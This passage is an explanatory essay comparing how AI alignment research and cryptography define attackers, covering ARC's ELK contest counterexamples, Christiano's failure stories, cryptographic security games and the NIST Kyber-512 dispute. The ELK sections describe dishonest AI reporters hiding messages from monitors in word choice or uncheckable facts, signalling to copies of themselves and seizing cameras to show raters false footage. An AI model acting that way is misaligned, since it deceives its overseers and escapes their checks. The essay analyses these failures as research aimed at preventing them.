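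ARC could add to the list during the contest by posting a new counterexample in the comments, and later entries then had to deal with it as well. Entrants could ignore the possibility of learned optimisation, in which a model carries out searches that nobody programmed, in the original predictor, but not if their own training method would encourage it. The adversary could therefore differ between proposals, but only under rules that applied to everyone.

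### Which entries won

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No entry won the top prize of $50,000.

Every family of proposals had a counterexample, so the award depended mainly on whether the counterexample needed a new assumption. The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter for giving answers that help another AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by hiding messages in its choice of words. ARC thought such hidden channels are essentially always available, so entries that failed this way got only an honorable mention. Some entrants blocked the channel by allowing few possible answers and checking them for consistency. To defeat these entries, the reporter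 had to hide its message in made-up facts that nobody could check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded these entries prizes.

| Family of proposals | How a dishonest reporter could still succeed | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | It uses that state to choose at random among stories people would accept | Honorable mention |
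| Penalise reporters that help to predict people's beliefs | It scrambles its model of people so that nothing else can use it | Honorable mention |
| Reward answers that help another AI | It hides messages in facts that nobody can check | Prize |
| Require similar answers in similar situations | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change | Prize |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | It finds out what people will believe from fewer variables than the truth requires | Prize |
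| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compression keeps only what a person would conclude | Prize |
| Change the predictor's state and see whether the answers change sensibly | It recognises the change and simulates a person's answer to it | Prize |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A new way of predicting appears suddenly, and simulating people is the easiest way to cover it | Prize |

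ARC could not always tell whether a counterexample was new. One counterexample to the limit on reading the predictor had the same structure as the one in which a robber fixes the camera, and ARC was unsure whether to count it as new. Most entries proposing this limit had other ingredients that required a more complicated answer. ARC also acknowledged making many fuzzy judgment calls and applying slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

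Because ARC's list of counterexamples grew, later entries may have faced more of them than earlier ones. An early entry that won a prize was therefore not necessarily better than a similar late entry that won nothing. To compare the two, ARC would have had to test the early entry against the counterexamples it added later.

### A reader's charge of inconsistency

One reader objected in the comments on the rules that ARC was not holding every proposal to the same adversary. Consistency checks depend on the reporter not knowing what other copies of itself are saying, but a superintelligent system might get around this by leaving hints for its copies in the outside world. If ARC assumes the system isn't clever enough to do that, the reader argued, it should assume the same limit when judging the human-operator method, which fails because the system can think of things that no person could.

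ARC agreed that, in the worst case, an escape of this kind would defeat every proposal in its report. It had left escapes out of the contest for every proposal, and said it would certainly pay $50,000 for a method if an escape was the only counterexample it could find. It said that choosing which counterexamples to tackle first was a "complicated aesthetic judgment".

ARC thus gave all the entrants the same exemption. It is still a little odd to imagine a system that understands transistors better than any person but never uses this knowledge to contact its copies. ARC's answer is partly that the SmartVault controls many actuators, whereas a reporter in training could use only side channels, and gradient descent may not produce a reporter that looks for them. If the reporter does search for ways out, ARC would want to question whatever part of it evaluates the possible escapes. ARC regarded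 this as a messy problem to return to later.

### The defender's budget and assumptions

An ELK method also has to be competitive. Christiano and colleagues compare it with an "unaligned benchmark", which is the same system trained without any attempt to make it report what it knows. A system trained with the method should need about as much computation to train, run about as fast and do its ordinary work about as well. This requirement limits the defender, and enforcing it against only some proposals would be unfair.

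A reader suspected that ARC was applying its competitiveness standard unevenly. The reader asked why, if a method is uncompetitive because it forces the predictor to think in human concepts, a penalty that pushes training from a fast, simple reporter to a slow, complex one isn't uncompetitive too. ARC answered that most of the cost is in the predictor. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost brings it only to 20%, whereas changing how the predictor thinks might make it much worse at its job. By this reasoning, the same standard applies to both methods, but changing the predictor reduces competitiveness far more.

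AI-assisted science is the clearest case of a method failing because of the computation budget, but the other counterexamples depend on the budget too. In the contest rules, the human network includes everything that people can learn with AI help within that budget. With unlimited computation, people might learn all the information the predictor has, and then a reporter that simulated them would give the right answers.

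Another reader therefore asked whether ARC considered ELK solved if cost didn't matter. ARC guessed that it was not, because people would still have only a finite amount of training data, they might never work out all the science however long they took, and the process might produce an AI with aims of its own. ARC described these objections as "a bit of a mess". Elsewhere in the discussion, it said that using AI to do science felt as if it would work with enough computation, and that this was one reason for emphasising competitiveness. The case against AI-assisted science is therefore much weaker without a limit on cost, so a developer willing to pay several times the usual amount can't assume that ARC's verdict applies.

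Christiano and colleagues also made more generous assumptions for some methods than for others. They assumed error-free labels for all of them. For debate and similar schemes, they further assumed that the AI assistants would be honest and do science as well as they could, despite many doubts about whether anyone can train such assistants. They made a similar assumption for imitative generalization. This doesn't undermine the refutations, because a method that fails under generous assumptions would also fail without them. But debate might have several other faults that the analysis never reached, so its failure here doesn't make it equal to a penalty that failed without such assumptions.

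### Three earlier stories

Christiano had already tested three proposals this way in *My research methodology*. In his story of how human feedback could fail, the AI's plan is to take over the cameras and show the raters convincing but false footage.

Iterated amplification is meant to prevent this by giving the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. In Christiano's story of how it fails, an AI learns a model of the world by gradient descent on a huge number of videos. The model can predict things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. Finding this model takes far more work than the AI can do when answering a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous to store, so nobody can divide the work into pieces for the assistants to check. Developers who refuse to use the model can't compete, but if they use it, a plan may again take over the cameras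 through computers that nobody is watching.

Imitative generalization would instead search for a model that people can understand. In the story of how it fails, the best model is a simulation of atoms, and the AI can read the video directly from it. Adding an explanation of how the atoms form people and cameras would make the model less probable in advance without improving its predictions, so the search leaves the explanation out. Christiano found this story, mentioned earlier, to be inconsistent. In his repaired version, the AI reasons about some things in broad terms, but its concepts are still lower-level than human ones, or simply alien.

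The later proposals faced a stronger adversary, in more exotic stories, but the earlier proposals would fail against it too. Unaided raters would also fail against the world model in the amplification story, because they understand even less of it than assisted raters do. A proposal that fails only in the more exotic story has some advantage over one that fails in the ordinary camera story, provided that it does handle the ordinary one.

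Christiano also has a rule for keeping the class of adversaries the same across methods. When every method seems doomed, he reexamines the stories and may add an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible. He then discards every story that violates it. One such assumption, which he calls strategy stealing, is roughly that an AI can keep people safe while gathering influence for them to use later. If he adopts it to save one method, he can't use stories that contradict it against the others, and he would have to reconsider any method he had rejected only because of those stories.

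### How far the charge holds

There is little evidence that ARC assumed a more capable model when judging some proposals than when judging others. ARC explained how its two most obviously conflicting assumptions could both be true, and under the contest rules, every entrant faced the whole list. But nobody has described a single world in enough detail to show that all nine features occur together, so a combination of penalties might still work in every situation that can actually arise.

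The list also sets no limit on capability. Five of the nine features involve something arbitrarily large or severe, and the breaker may choose how large after seeing the proposal. ARC would count two penalties as failures even if one failed with a predictor slightly bigger than today's and the other only with one a trillion times bigger. Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example could not grow without limit, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they don't say where the limit lies. ARC's counterexamples can therefore show that a proposal fails in the worst case, but not which of two failed proposals would work with a more capable model.

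## How does cryptography state exactly what an attacker can do?

Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows how their system works. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published this rule in 1883, in a list of requirements for military ciphers. A cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has a full description of it, as long as the key remains secret. If the design also had to stay secret, an army would need a new cipher whenever the design leaked, whereas users can change a key in minutes. Kerckhoffs's principle specifies what the attacker knows, but not the attacker's goals, access or resources.

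In *My research methodology*, Christiano compares his own work to the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. Researchers gradually turned these stories into formal definitions, such as Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's definition of semantic security. Roughly, an encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing a ciphertext (an encrypted message) lets an attacker work out nothing new about the message except its length. Christiano adds that cryptographers still go back to informal stories when they need a new definition.

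### Guessing one bit

Goldwasser and Micali showed that semantic security is equivalent to a condition that is easier to use, which cryptographers usually present as a game. It applies to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, set it out in these steps:

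1. A referee generates the two keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The referee picks one of them at random, encrypts it and hands over the result, called the challenge.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

The adversary can encrypt any message with the public key, so this is a chosen-plaintext attack. Since the adversary also picks the two messages, a scheme fails even if it leaks only the last letter of a message. Encryption must also involve some randomness, because if a message were always encrypted the same way, the adversary could encrypt both messages and see which result matches the challenge.

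The adversary's advantage is

2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1.

The advantage is 0 for an adversary who flips a coin, 0.5 for one who is right three times in four, and 1 for one who is always right. The scheme is secure if the advantage is negligible for every adversary whose running time grows no faster than some power of the key length k. "Negligible" means that for every constant c, the advantage is below 1/k^c for all large enough k.

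All four parts of the threat model are now fixed, so nobody has to imagine a particular attack. The adversary's goal is to guess the bit. It knows everything except the private key and the random choices made during encryption, its access consists of the public key, and its resources are limited to polynomial time.

### Adding a decryption oracle

Attackers can sometimes get a system to decrypt messages for them. For example, a server may respond differently depending on whether a decrypted message has the right format. Cryptographers model this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question. Here, the oracle decrypts whatever the adversary submits. In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, also called a lunchtime attack, the adversary can use the oracle only before receiving the challenge, which is the ciphertext it must try to break. In an adaptive attack, the adversary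 can keep using the oracle afterwards on anything except the challenge.

That exception looks artificial, since someone with access to a decryption device would presumably decrypt the message they care about. Bellare and colleagues concede this, but say that protocols for agreeing on session keys effectively create such a situation. They also say that schemes that pass the test are harder to misuse as parts of larger systems.

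The oracle makes a great difference to ElGamal encryption, which works with the powers of a public number g modulo a large prime. The recipient chooses a secret number a and publishes h = g^a. To encrypt a message m, which must be a power of g, the sender picks a random r and sends the pair (g^r, m × h^r). The recipient raises the first number to the power a, which gives h^r, and divides the second number by h^r to recover m.

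ElGamal is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, someone who sees g^a and g^r cannot efficiently distinguish g^(ar) from a random power of g. Since h^r equals g^(ar), multiplying m by h^r hides m as well as multiplying it by a random power of g would.

The adaptive attack works without breaking this assumption. In an example with the prime 23, g = 2 and a = 6, h is 18. The adversary submits the messages 3 and 4, and the referee encrypts 3 with r = 4, which gives (16, 12). The adversary doubles the second number to get 24, which is 1 modulo 23. The pair (16, 1) differs from the challenge, so the oracle has to decrypt it and returns 6. Half of 6 is 3, so the adversary knows the referee chose 3. The same attack works with a prime of any size and gives an advantage of 1.

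In 1998, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a scheme that prevents this attack. Their ciphertext has four numbers: g₁^r, g₂^r, m × h^r, and a check value that the sender computes from r and a hash (a short digest) of the other three. The recipient recomputes the check value using additional secret numbers and rejects the ciphertext if the two values differ. Doubling the third number changes the hash, so the old check value no longer matches and the oracle reports only that the ciphertext is invalid. Cramer and Shoup proved their scheme secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks under the same Diffie–Hellman assumption and a standard assumption about the hash function.

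The security proofs for ElGamal and Cramer–Shoup concern different adversaries, and ElGamal has no proof against the adversary that Cramer and Shoup considered. An engineer who knew only that both schemes had security proofs might well choose ElGamal, because its ciphertexts are half as long.

### Which definitions imply which

An attacker may also want to alter a message without reading it, for instance to turn a bid of $100 into one of $101. A scheme is non-malleable if an adversary who sees a ciphertext cannot produce a different one whose message is meaningfully related to the original message. Combining the two goals with the three attacks gives six definitions of security. For each pair of definitions, Bellare and colleagues worked out whether a scheme that meets one must also meet the other.

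| A scheme that meets this definition | must also meet |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable, chosen-plaintext | None of the others |
| Indistinguishable, lunchtime | Indistinguishable, chosen-plaintext |
| Indistinguishable, adaptive | All of the others |
| Non-malleable, chosen-plaintext | Indistinguishable, chosen-plaintext |
| Non-malleable, lunchtime | Both chosen-plaintext definitions; indistinguishable, lunchtime |
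| Non-malleable, adaptive | All of the others |

Cryptographers prove that one security property implies another by turning any successful attack on the second into a successful attack on the first. For example, suppose an adversary with the adaptive decryption oracle can alter ciphertexts in a meaningful way. It can then guess the hidden bit, which determines which of two messages was encrypted, by altering the challenge ciphertext, having the oracle decrypt the result, and checking which message the answer is related to. Its advantage in guessing the bit is half its advantage in altering messages, so if the guessing advantage is negligible, the altering advantage must be too.

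To prove that one definition does not imply another, cryptographers construct a scheme that meets only the first. For example, any scheme that hides messages from a lunchtime attacker can be modified to encrypt each message twice, first unchanged and then with every bit flipped, with the recipient decrypting only the first half. The new scheme still hides messages from a lunchtime attacker, but anyone can swap the halves to get a valid encryption of the flipped message. Hiding messages from a lunchtime attacker therefore doesn't guarantee non-malleability, even against an attacker with no oracle. The reverse implication also fails, so neither definition is stronger than the other, just as neither power included the other in the earlier example of random checks and review by a copy.

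These results settle many comparisons without any new attack. A scheme that hides messages from the adaptive attacker needs no separate proof that it is non-malleable. Bellare and colleagues point out that this applies to Cramer and Shoup's scheme.

### Concrete security

Cryptographers use concrete security to judge whether a 128-bit key is long enough, because a statement about all polynomial-time adversaries can't settle that. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) explains that a system is (q, t, ε)-secure if no algorithm that makes at most q queries and uses at most t units of computing resources can break it with probability above ε. Here q and t limit what the attacker can do, and ε is the largest chance of a break that the claim allows.

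In *Another Look at Provable Security*, Menezes (2012) lists three ingredients of a security proof: a definition that covers the adversary's capabilities and goals, the assumptions, and a reduction, which turns any attack on the system into an attack on something simpler. CBC-MAC, for example, attaches tags to messages so that the recipient can detect tampering. It is built from a block cipher, which scrambles fixed-length blocks under a secret key. Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway proved that, for q messages of m blocks each, with l bits per block, the adversary's advantage against CBC-MAC is at most q²m²/2^(l−1) plus the advantage against the cipher itself with mq queries and slightly more time.

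With the AES cipher, l is 128. If the attacker sees 2^50 blocks in total, the extra term is 2^100/2^127 = 2^−27. If the attacker's advantage against AES is at most 2^−21, the total stays below 2^−20. Cryptanalysts can therefore study AES instead of each of the hundreds of protocols that use it.

The extra term comes from collisions, in which two random blocks happen to be equal. Under a fixed key, a block cipher turns different inputs into different outputs, so the outputs for q different inputs never repeat. Truly random n-bit blocks sometimes do, and an observer can use this to tell the two apart. Among q blocks there are about q²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 1/2^n. The chance of at least one match is therefore at most

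q²/2^(n+1).

This is called the birthday bound, after the puzzle about how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. For q = 2^32, the bound is 2^64/2^65 = 1/2 for 64-bit blocks, where the actual chance is about 39%, and 2^64/2^129 = 2^−65 for 128-bit blocks. That many 64-bit blocks come to about 34 gigabytes, which a busy connection can easily carry.

Because the number of queries, q, is part of the claim, readers can notice if someone changes it. An analyst who allowed 2^16 queries against the 64-bit cipher and 2^48 against the 128-bit one would get 2^−33 for both and might call the ciphers equally good.

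### A power nobody meant to grant

Even a definition with every number filled in can give the attacker more power than intended. Under the usual definition, a system is insecure if a fast attack exists, however hard that attack would be to find. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway noticed one consequence of this. With AES, for example, the attack could be a giant table that lists every key beside its encryption of a fixed block, since looking up a key in the table is quick. The first version of their paper, from 1994, measured an attack only by its running time. They later added the length of the program to that measure, so a table with 2^128 entries counts as at least 2^128.

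Bernstein and Lange showed that smaller tables cause the same problem. One of their examples is P-256, a standard elliptic curve with about 2^256 points, used in many encryption and signature systems. The public key Q is a known point P added to itself k times, and the attacker wants to find k. The attack uses walks in which the current point determines the next step, so two walks that meet stay together. Each walk stops at the first point with a certain easily recognised pattern.

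Before seeing any public key, the attacker runs a vast number of walks from known multiples of P and stores about 2^86 of their end points in a table. Together these walks cover about 2^170 points. Given Q, the attacker starts a new walk from a random combination of P and Q. Each step has about a 2^170/2^256 = 2^−86 chance of landing on a covered point, so a walk of about 2^86 steps has a good chance of joining an old one. The new walk then follows the old one to a stored end point, and the attacker can compute k with simple arithmetic. Without the table, the standard attack takes about 2^128 steps.

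The table below shows their estimates for four systems that were each supposed to take about 2^128 operations to break. The estimates assume that the DSA user has already lengthened one parameter to block the attack just described.

| System | Cost of attack if preparation is free | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 2^86 | About 2^128 operations |
| P-256 | 2^86 | About 2^170 operations |
| DSA-3072 | About 2^109 | Discrete logarithms of about 2^104 primes |
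| RSA-3072 | 2^125 | Sifting about 2^125.5 pairs of integers |

Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about, because the preparation takes far too much computation. But the definition ignores that computation, and the resulting error varies between systems. It makes RSA-3072 look about 2^39 times harder to break than AES-128, though cryptographers had rated them about equal. The comparison was distorted even though all the systems faced the same class of adversaries, because that class included attackers who could not exist.

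Leaving preparation out of the count of an attacker's operations can mislead someone choosing between systems. A known attack breaks elliptic curves over a field with 2^210 elements in 2^91 operations. The field with 2^211 elements has no such weakness, so specialists would all choose it. But if preparation is not counted, curves over either field can be broken in about 2^70 operations, and the known weakness no longer affects the comparison.

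Bernstein and Lange argue that assuming free preparation can make a system less secure, though people sometimes defend the assumption as cautious. They give the example of a DSA user whose system can only just handle the recommended sizes, 3072 bits for one parameter and 256 for another. To make both parameters equally resistant to the imaginary attacks that free preparation allows, this user would lengthen the second to about 330 bits and shorten the first to about 2705 to compensate. The system would then be several bits weaker against real attackers than before.

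Another defence is that attackers can spread the work of preparation over many targets. But for P-256, preparation takes 2^170 operations. Spread over 2^40 targets, that is still 2^130 per target, more than attacking each key from scratch.

### The HMAC dispute

Computer scientists call an attacker non-uniform if it may start with helpful information, or "advice", no matter how much computation finding that information would take. In 2012 a dispute broke out over whether a well-known proof, published by Bellare in 2006, had relied on such attackers. The proof shows that HMAC, a widely used way to authenticate messages with a hash function, is secure if one component of the hash function is hard to tell from a random function. At one step, it uses an adversary that already contains the two messages most likely to collide. Such a pair must exist, but nobody has a feasible way to find it.

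Bellare then estimated that the theorem protects users up to about 2^44 queries for HMAC with the hash function MD5 and 2^60 with SHA-1, assuming that no attack on the component does better than trying every key. Koblitz (2012), in *Non-uniformity*, agrees that the assumption is reasonable for attacks someone could find. But much better attacks exist if the attack can use advice it didn't have to compute.

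To explain why, he imagines a monkey that predicts the results of football matches at random. Over enough seasons, the monkey will have one that looks impressive, and free advice is like knowing in advance which season that will be. Similarly, among all the ways to combine some of the component's output bits for a fixed message, at least one will produce one bit value noticeably more often than the other over all possible keys. An adversary that starts with this combination has an advantage of about 2^−64 against MD5's component, compared with about 2^−128 for guessing keys. Koblitz calculates that the theorem then gives no guarantee beyond 2^20 queries for MD5 and 2^28 for SHA-1.

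Koblitz quotes an email in which Bellare replied that a concrete framework is "inherently non-uniform". The cryptographer Yehuda Lindell wrote that the proof had no flaw. They have a point about the theorem, which is valid if the attacker may have free advice, but the estimate of 2^44 queries assumes an attacker without it. The proof and the estimate used different classes of adversaries, which is the same mistake as comparing two alignment proposals against different adversaries.

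### Repairing the definition

In *Another look at non-uniformity*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) argue that proofs meant for practice should not use the non-uniform model. The usual way to exclude free advice is to require a single attack that works on a whole family of systems. Bernstein and Lange advise against this because it gives up on claims about specific systems such as AES or P-256. One could define the security of a family of 2^128 AES variants, but people use only one of them, and it would be unclear how to compare two specific ciphers.

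If an attack's cost is measured by counting the logic gates in a circuit, a precomputed table still gives an advantage, since the attack can look up many entries at once by sorting them. If cost is instead measured as chip area multiplied by running time, the advantage disappears except for attacks with a very low chance of success, below about 2^−32 for a single AES-128 key. A chip large enough to store the table could instead hold a huge number of processors, which would break P-256 at about the same cost without any precomputation.

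Their other recommendation is to count only attacks that a small program could write out with limited computation. This excludes all the prepared attacks in their paper. They acknowledge the objection that real attackers may not be limited to what a small program can write, since people working together have produced programs many gigabytes long. They answer that a small program could in principle simulate a world in which intelligent beings evolve and look for attacks, but this answer depends on a conjecture about how much computation the simulation would take.

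They also suggest separate proofs for how likely an attack is to succeed and what resources it needs. If researchers later change how they measure resources, they can keep the first proof and redo only the second. The change would still mean revising most of the theorems in the field.

Cryptographers can also state how much advice the attacker gets. The 2018 slides for *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models* give the attacker S bits. Without advice, an attacker who takes T steps and uses no special features of a group with N elements finds a discrete logarithm, such as k above, with probability at most about T²/N. With S stored end points, the method used against P-256 raises this to about ST²/N. Comparing the two probabilities shows how much of the attacker's success depends on preparation.

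### Applying this to alignment

An alignment claim could have the same form. For the random checks described earlier, the claim might be that no model trained with at most C operations that sees the results of at most q past checks can get a harmful output past the reviewers with probability above ε. For review by a copy, the claim would also need a limit on how many bits the copies can exchange. To compare the two methods, researchers would set the same limits for both before anyone looked for attacks.

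Proofs that one power implies another would also help. If someone proved that any model able to coordinate with its copies can also predict the checks, that would rule out a model that can coordinate but not predict them. Random checks did better than review by a copy only against that kind of model, so review by a copy would be at least as good in every remaining case.

Ignoring the computation used for preparation causes a similar problem in alignment analysis, where a breaker may imagine a model that already contains a message capable of deceiving every reviewer. Even if such a message exists, training might not be able to find it with the available computation. ARC accepts stories like this because it wants a method that works however the model reasons. If the aim is to rank methods for models that developers might train, the capability bound should include the computation needed to find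 the message.

Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent of the last step of the cryptographic game, in which the referee checks the adversary's guess against a recorded bit. One could try to write a game for the SmartVault in which the adversary chooses a predictor within stated limits, the developers train a reporter, and the adversary wins if the reporter reports that the diamond is safe when the predictor knows it is gone. Every part of this game could be defined exactly except what it means for the predictor to "know" something. The problem is easier when questions have a mathematically correct answer, as in theoretical work on debate, where researchers can prove results about debaters with bounded or unbounded computing power.

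Christiano admits in *My research methodology* that his definition of a plausible failure is vague. A theorist can specify every point and connection of a network on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree, because theorists seldom write out the whole network either, and he can make the important parts of a story quite specific, such as the order in which a model searches for logical deductions. He also believes a precise problem underlies the informal one. Until someone states that precise problem, two analysts can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it has defeated a proposal.

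## How did NIST compare rival encryption schemes, and why was its measure disputed?

Experts can agree on what counts as a successful attack and still disagree about the resources it would take, as happened when NIST, the US standards agency, set out to choose encryption and signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. In its 2016 call for proposals, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Structure of memory access in sieving* (Bernstein, 2023), NIST warned that it might sometimes be impossible to show that one candidate was better than another. It therefore did not want people to treat the process as a competition, although it still had to choose among the candidates.

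### Five categories

NIST fixed the attacker's goal and access in the *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* part of the call. For general-purpose encryption, a scheme had to withstand adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks, and submitters could assume the attacker obtained at most 2^64 decryptions. For signatures, the attacker could see signatures on up to 2^64 messages of its choice.

The attacker's resources were harder to specify, because nobody knew what quantum algorithms people would discover or how fast and cheap quantum computers would become. NIST therefore defined five security categories instead of asking for an exact security level. It defined them by comparison with two well-studied kinds of attack on existing standards: searching for the key of the AES cipher, and searching for a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash.

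| Category | Breaking the scheme must cost about as much as, or more than | Classical gates | Quantum gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key search on AES-128 | 2^143 | 2^170/MAXDEPTH |
| 2 | Collision search on a 256-bit hash | 2^146 | No estimate |
| 3 | Key search on AES-192 | 2^207 | 2^233/MAXDEPTH |
| 4 | Collision search on a 384-bit hash | 2^210 | No estimate |
| 5 | Key search on AES-256 | 2^272 | 2^298/MAXDEPTH |

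A gate is one elementary logical operation, and MAXDEPTH is the largest number of gates that a quantum computer can perform one after another. NIST suggested values from 2^40 to 2^96. The quantum computers envisaged at the time could perform roughly 2^40 gates in a year. Performing 2^96 would take a millennium, even with atom-sized components and signals travelling at the speed of light.

MAXDEPTH matters because of Grover's algorithm, a quantum method that searches N keys in about √N steps, which have to run in sequence. A machine limited to D steps covers about D² keys, so the attacker needs N/D² machines, which together take N/D steps. Halving MAXDEPTH therefore doubles the total work. By NIST's formula, finding an AES-128 key takes 2^130 quantum gates if MAXDEPTH is 2^40, and 2^106 if it is 2^64.

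A scheme belonged in a security category only if every attack on it met the category's threshold under every measure of computing resources that NIST considered potentially relevant in practice. NIST could then compare the speed and size of schemes that were about equally secure. This kind of comparison holds the attacker's resources fixed to find the most efficient design that withstands the attack.

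### Why memory changes the answer

The dispute was about Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber, the method NIST selected in 2022 for setting up encryption keys. Kyber relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker who can find the shortest step between points in a certain lattice can recover the key. One of the best methods, sieving, collects a list of steps, adds and subtracts pairs to find shorter ones, and repeats the process with the results. Storing the list takes a vast amount of memory.

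Cryptographers give the work an attack requires as a power of two and call the exponent "bits", so each extra bit doubles the work. For Kyber-512, a simplified estimate called Core-SVP gives 2^118 iterations of the attack. Kyber's designers also estimated that the whole attack would take 2^151 bit operations, but thought this could be off by 16 bits in either direction. In April 2022 MATZOV, a research group in the Israeli military, published an improved attack that it estimated would take 2^137 operations, six bits below the 2^143 for breaking AES-128.

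These counts treat reading a bit from memory as a single operation, however large the memory is. In a real machine, a larger memory takes up more space, so signals travel further and use more energy. The designers of NTRU Prime, a rival lattice scheme, estimated from Intel's energy figures that reading one bit from a memory of N bits is equivalent to √N/2^5 bit operations. If N is 2^90, that is 2^40 operations. Trying AES keys one by one needs hardly any memory, so counting memory access raises the estimated difficulty of breaking Kyber-512 but not AES-128.

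In *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* (Moody, 2022), NIST announced that it planned to keep Kyber-512. It conceded that Kyber-512 might be a few bits weaker than AES-128 by gate count, but thought that, without major advances in attacks, memory was unlikely ever to become cheap enough to bring Kyber-512 below category 1.

A week later, Ray Perlner of NIST gave the numbers in Moody's thread. Estimates from the teams behind NTRU Prime and a related scheme, NTRU, suggested that memory added something like 20 to 40 bits, and Kyber-512 needed only six to reach the threshold. Perlner also considered the case in which all 16 bits of uncertainty favoured the attacker. With the lower memory estimate, the total is then 137 − 16 + 20 = 141 bits, just under the threshold. However, about five bits of MATZOV's improvement came from faster computation, which would hardly help an attacker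 who was waiting for memory, and adding those bits back brings the total to 146, above the threshold.

### Adding or multiplying

In October 2023 Daniel Bernstein, one of the designers of NTRU Prime, accused NIST of multiplying two amounts of work that it should have added. He made the accusation in *Re: Kyber security level?* (Bernstein, 2023), another thread on NIST's mailing list, and at greater length on the cr.yp.to blog.

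If an attack has n iterations, and each one requires effort c for computation and m for memory access, the total effort is n(c + m). In an example on the blog, n is 2^95, c is 2^25 and m is 2^35. Computation then takes about a thousandth of the effort of memory access, and the total is about 2^130. Multiplying all three numbers instead gives 2^155, which moves the result from well below AES-128's 2^143 to well above it.

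Bernstein thought NIST had taken its 40 bits from a table in the NTRU Prime documentation. For one version of that scheme, the table lists 2^129 iterations and total memory access equivalent to 2^169 bit operations, or 2^40 per iteration. It makes sense to multiply 2^40 by the number of iterations, but NIST had described the 40 bits as an addition to the count of bit operations. In Bernstein's view, this meant counting a full memory access for every bit operation, which would give 151 + 40 = 191 bits for the attacks known in 2020. He estimated that memory access in an attack on Kyber-512 would be equivalent to about 2^154 bit operations.

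Perlner replied that 151 and 154 were not comparable. The 151 left out memory but included several factors missing from Core-SVP, such as having to run the sieve many times, while the 154 included memory but left out those factors. He argued that 154 should be compared with 118 instead, and that the difference of 36 was close enough to "about 40". Running the sieve more often also means accessing memory more often, so many of the missing factors would multiply the effort of accessing memory. Perlner was confident that a full calculation would come out well above 154. He said NIST had never endorsed 191 as an accurate figure, and that NTRU Prime's estimate of the effort of accessing memory was probably somewhat too high.

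The cryptographer Chris Peikert also defended NIST, calling the accusation "categorically incorrect" and saying it should be withdrawn. In his small example, an algorithm performs 2^10 operations on 2^9 bits, and fetching each bit takes the equivalent of 2^6 operations, so memory access takes the equivalent of 2^9 × 2^6 = 2^15 operations. An analyst who thinks the algorithm performs only 2^4 operations, and therefore fetches only 2^4 bits, will estimate 2^4 × 2^6 = 2^10 for memory access, which is too low by a factor of 2^5.

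Bernstein answered that he had objected to multiplying memory by the computation inside each iteration, never to multiplying by the number of iterations. Another participant, Oscar Smith, made the same distinction.

The disagreement is therefore about the 33 bits between 118 and 151. If they all represent extra iterations, adding 36 bits for memory access in each iteration brings the total to 187 bits. If they all represent computation within iterations, the total is about 154. Smith understood the computation to be about 25 bits per iteration, which leaves 8 for extra iterations and a total of 118 + 8 + 36 = 162. MATZOV's attack removes 14 bits, but about five of those concern computation, so the total falls by only about nine, to roughly 153.

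This rough arithmetic suggests that both sides were partly right. Kyber-512 would still be about ten bits harder to break than AES-128, as NIST claimed. But that margin could not absorb 16 bits of bad luck, whereas the 34-bit margin from adding 40 to MATZOV's 137 could. Peikert found NIST's conclusion plausible, but said he had seen no detailed calculation of the effect and that it would be good if one were released.

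A proper calculation would also have to consider different attacks, because the best attack when memory use is ignored may be a poor one when it is counted. In December 2023 the cryptographer John Schanck reported estimates for one part of an attack on Kyber-512 that counted only memory access and data movement. All the rows below describe attacks on the same scheme.

| Processors | Memory per processor (bits) | Estimated operations |
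|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^97 | 2^133 |
| 2^37 | 2^60 | 2^142 |
| 2^57 | 2^40 | 2^148 |
| 2^97 | 1 | 2^159 |

Schanck first published 2^152 for the arrangement in the second row, then corrected it to 2^142 after other cryptanalysts pointed out that he had used an attack designed for a model that doesn't count memory access. He thought NIST's higher estimate contained the same mistake. In Bernstein's thread, he added that his results did not suggest Kyber-512 was weaker than AES-128, and that NIST's conclusion probably hadn't depended on the higher estimate. Bernstein replied that NIST should reconsider its assessment because it had treated such savings in memory access as mere conjecture.

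### The comparison with NTRU

Errors in one scheme's security estimate matter more when a rival is judged by a different standard. NIST left NTRU-509, the smallest version of NTRU, out of the figures and tables in its 2022 selection report. NTRU's designers had classified their scheme twice, once counting the resources an attack needs to move data and once ignoring them. NIST used the second classification, in which NTRU-509 didn't reach security category 1, and said this allowed a more direct comparison with the other finalists. A few months later, NIST defended Kyber-512 by counting the resources an attack needs for memory.

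The cr.yp.to blog gives Core-SVP estimates of 2^106 for NTRU-509 and 2^118 for Kyber-512. The table below applies the same adjustments to both, but the adjustments were worked out for Kyber, so the NTRU figures are approximate. Category 1 requires 143 bits.

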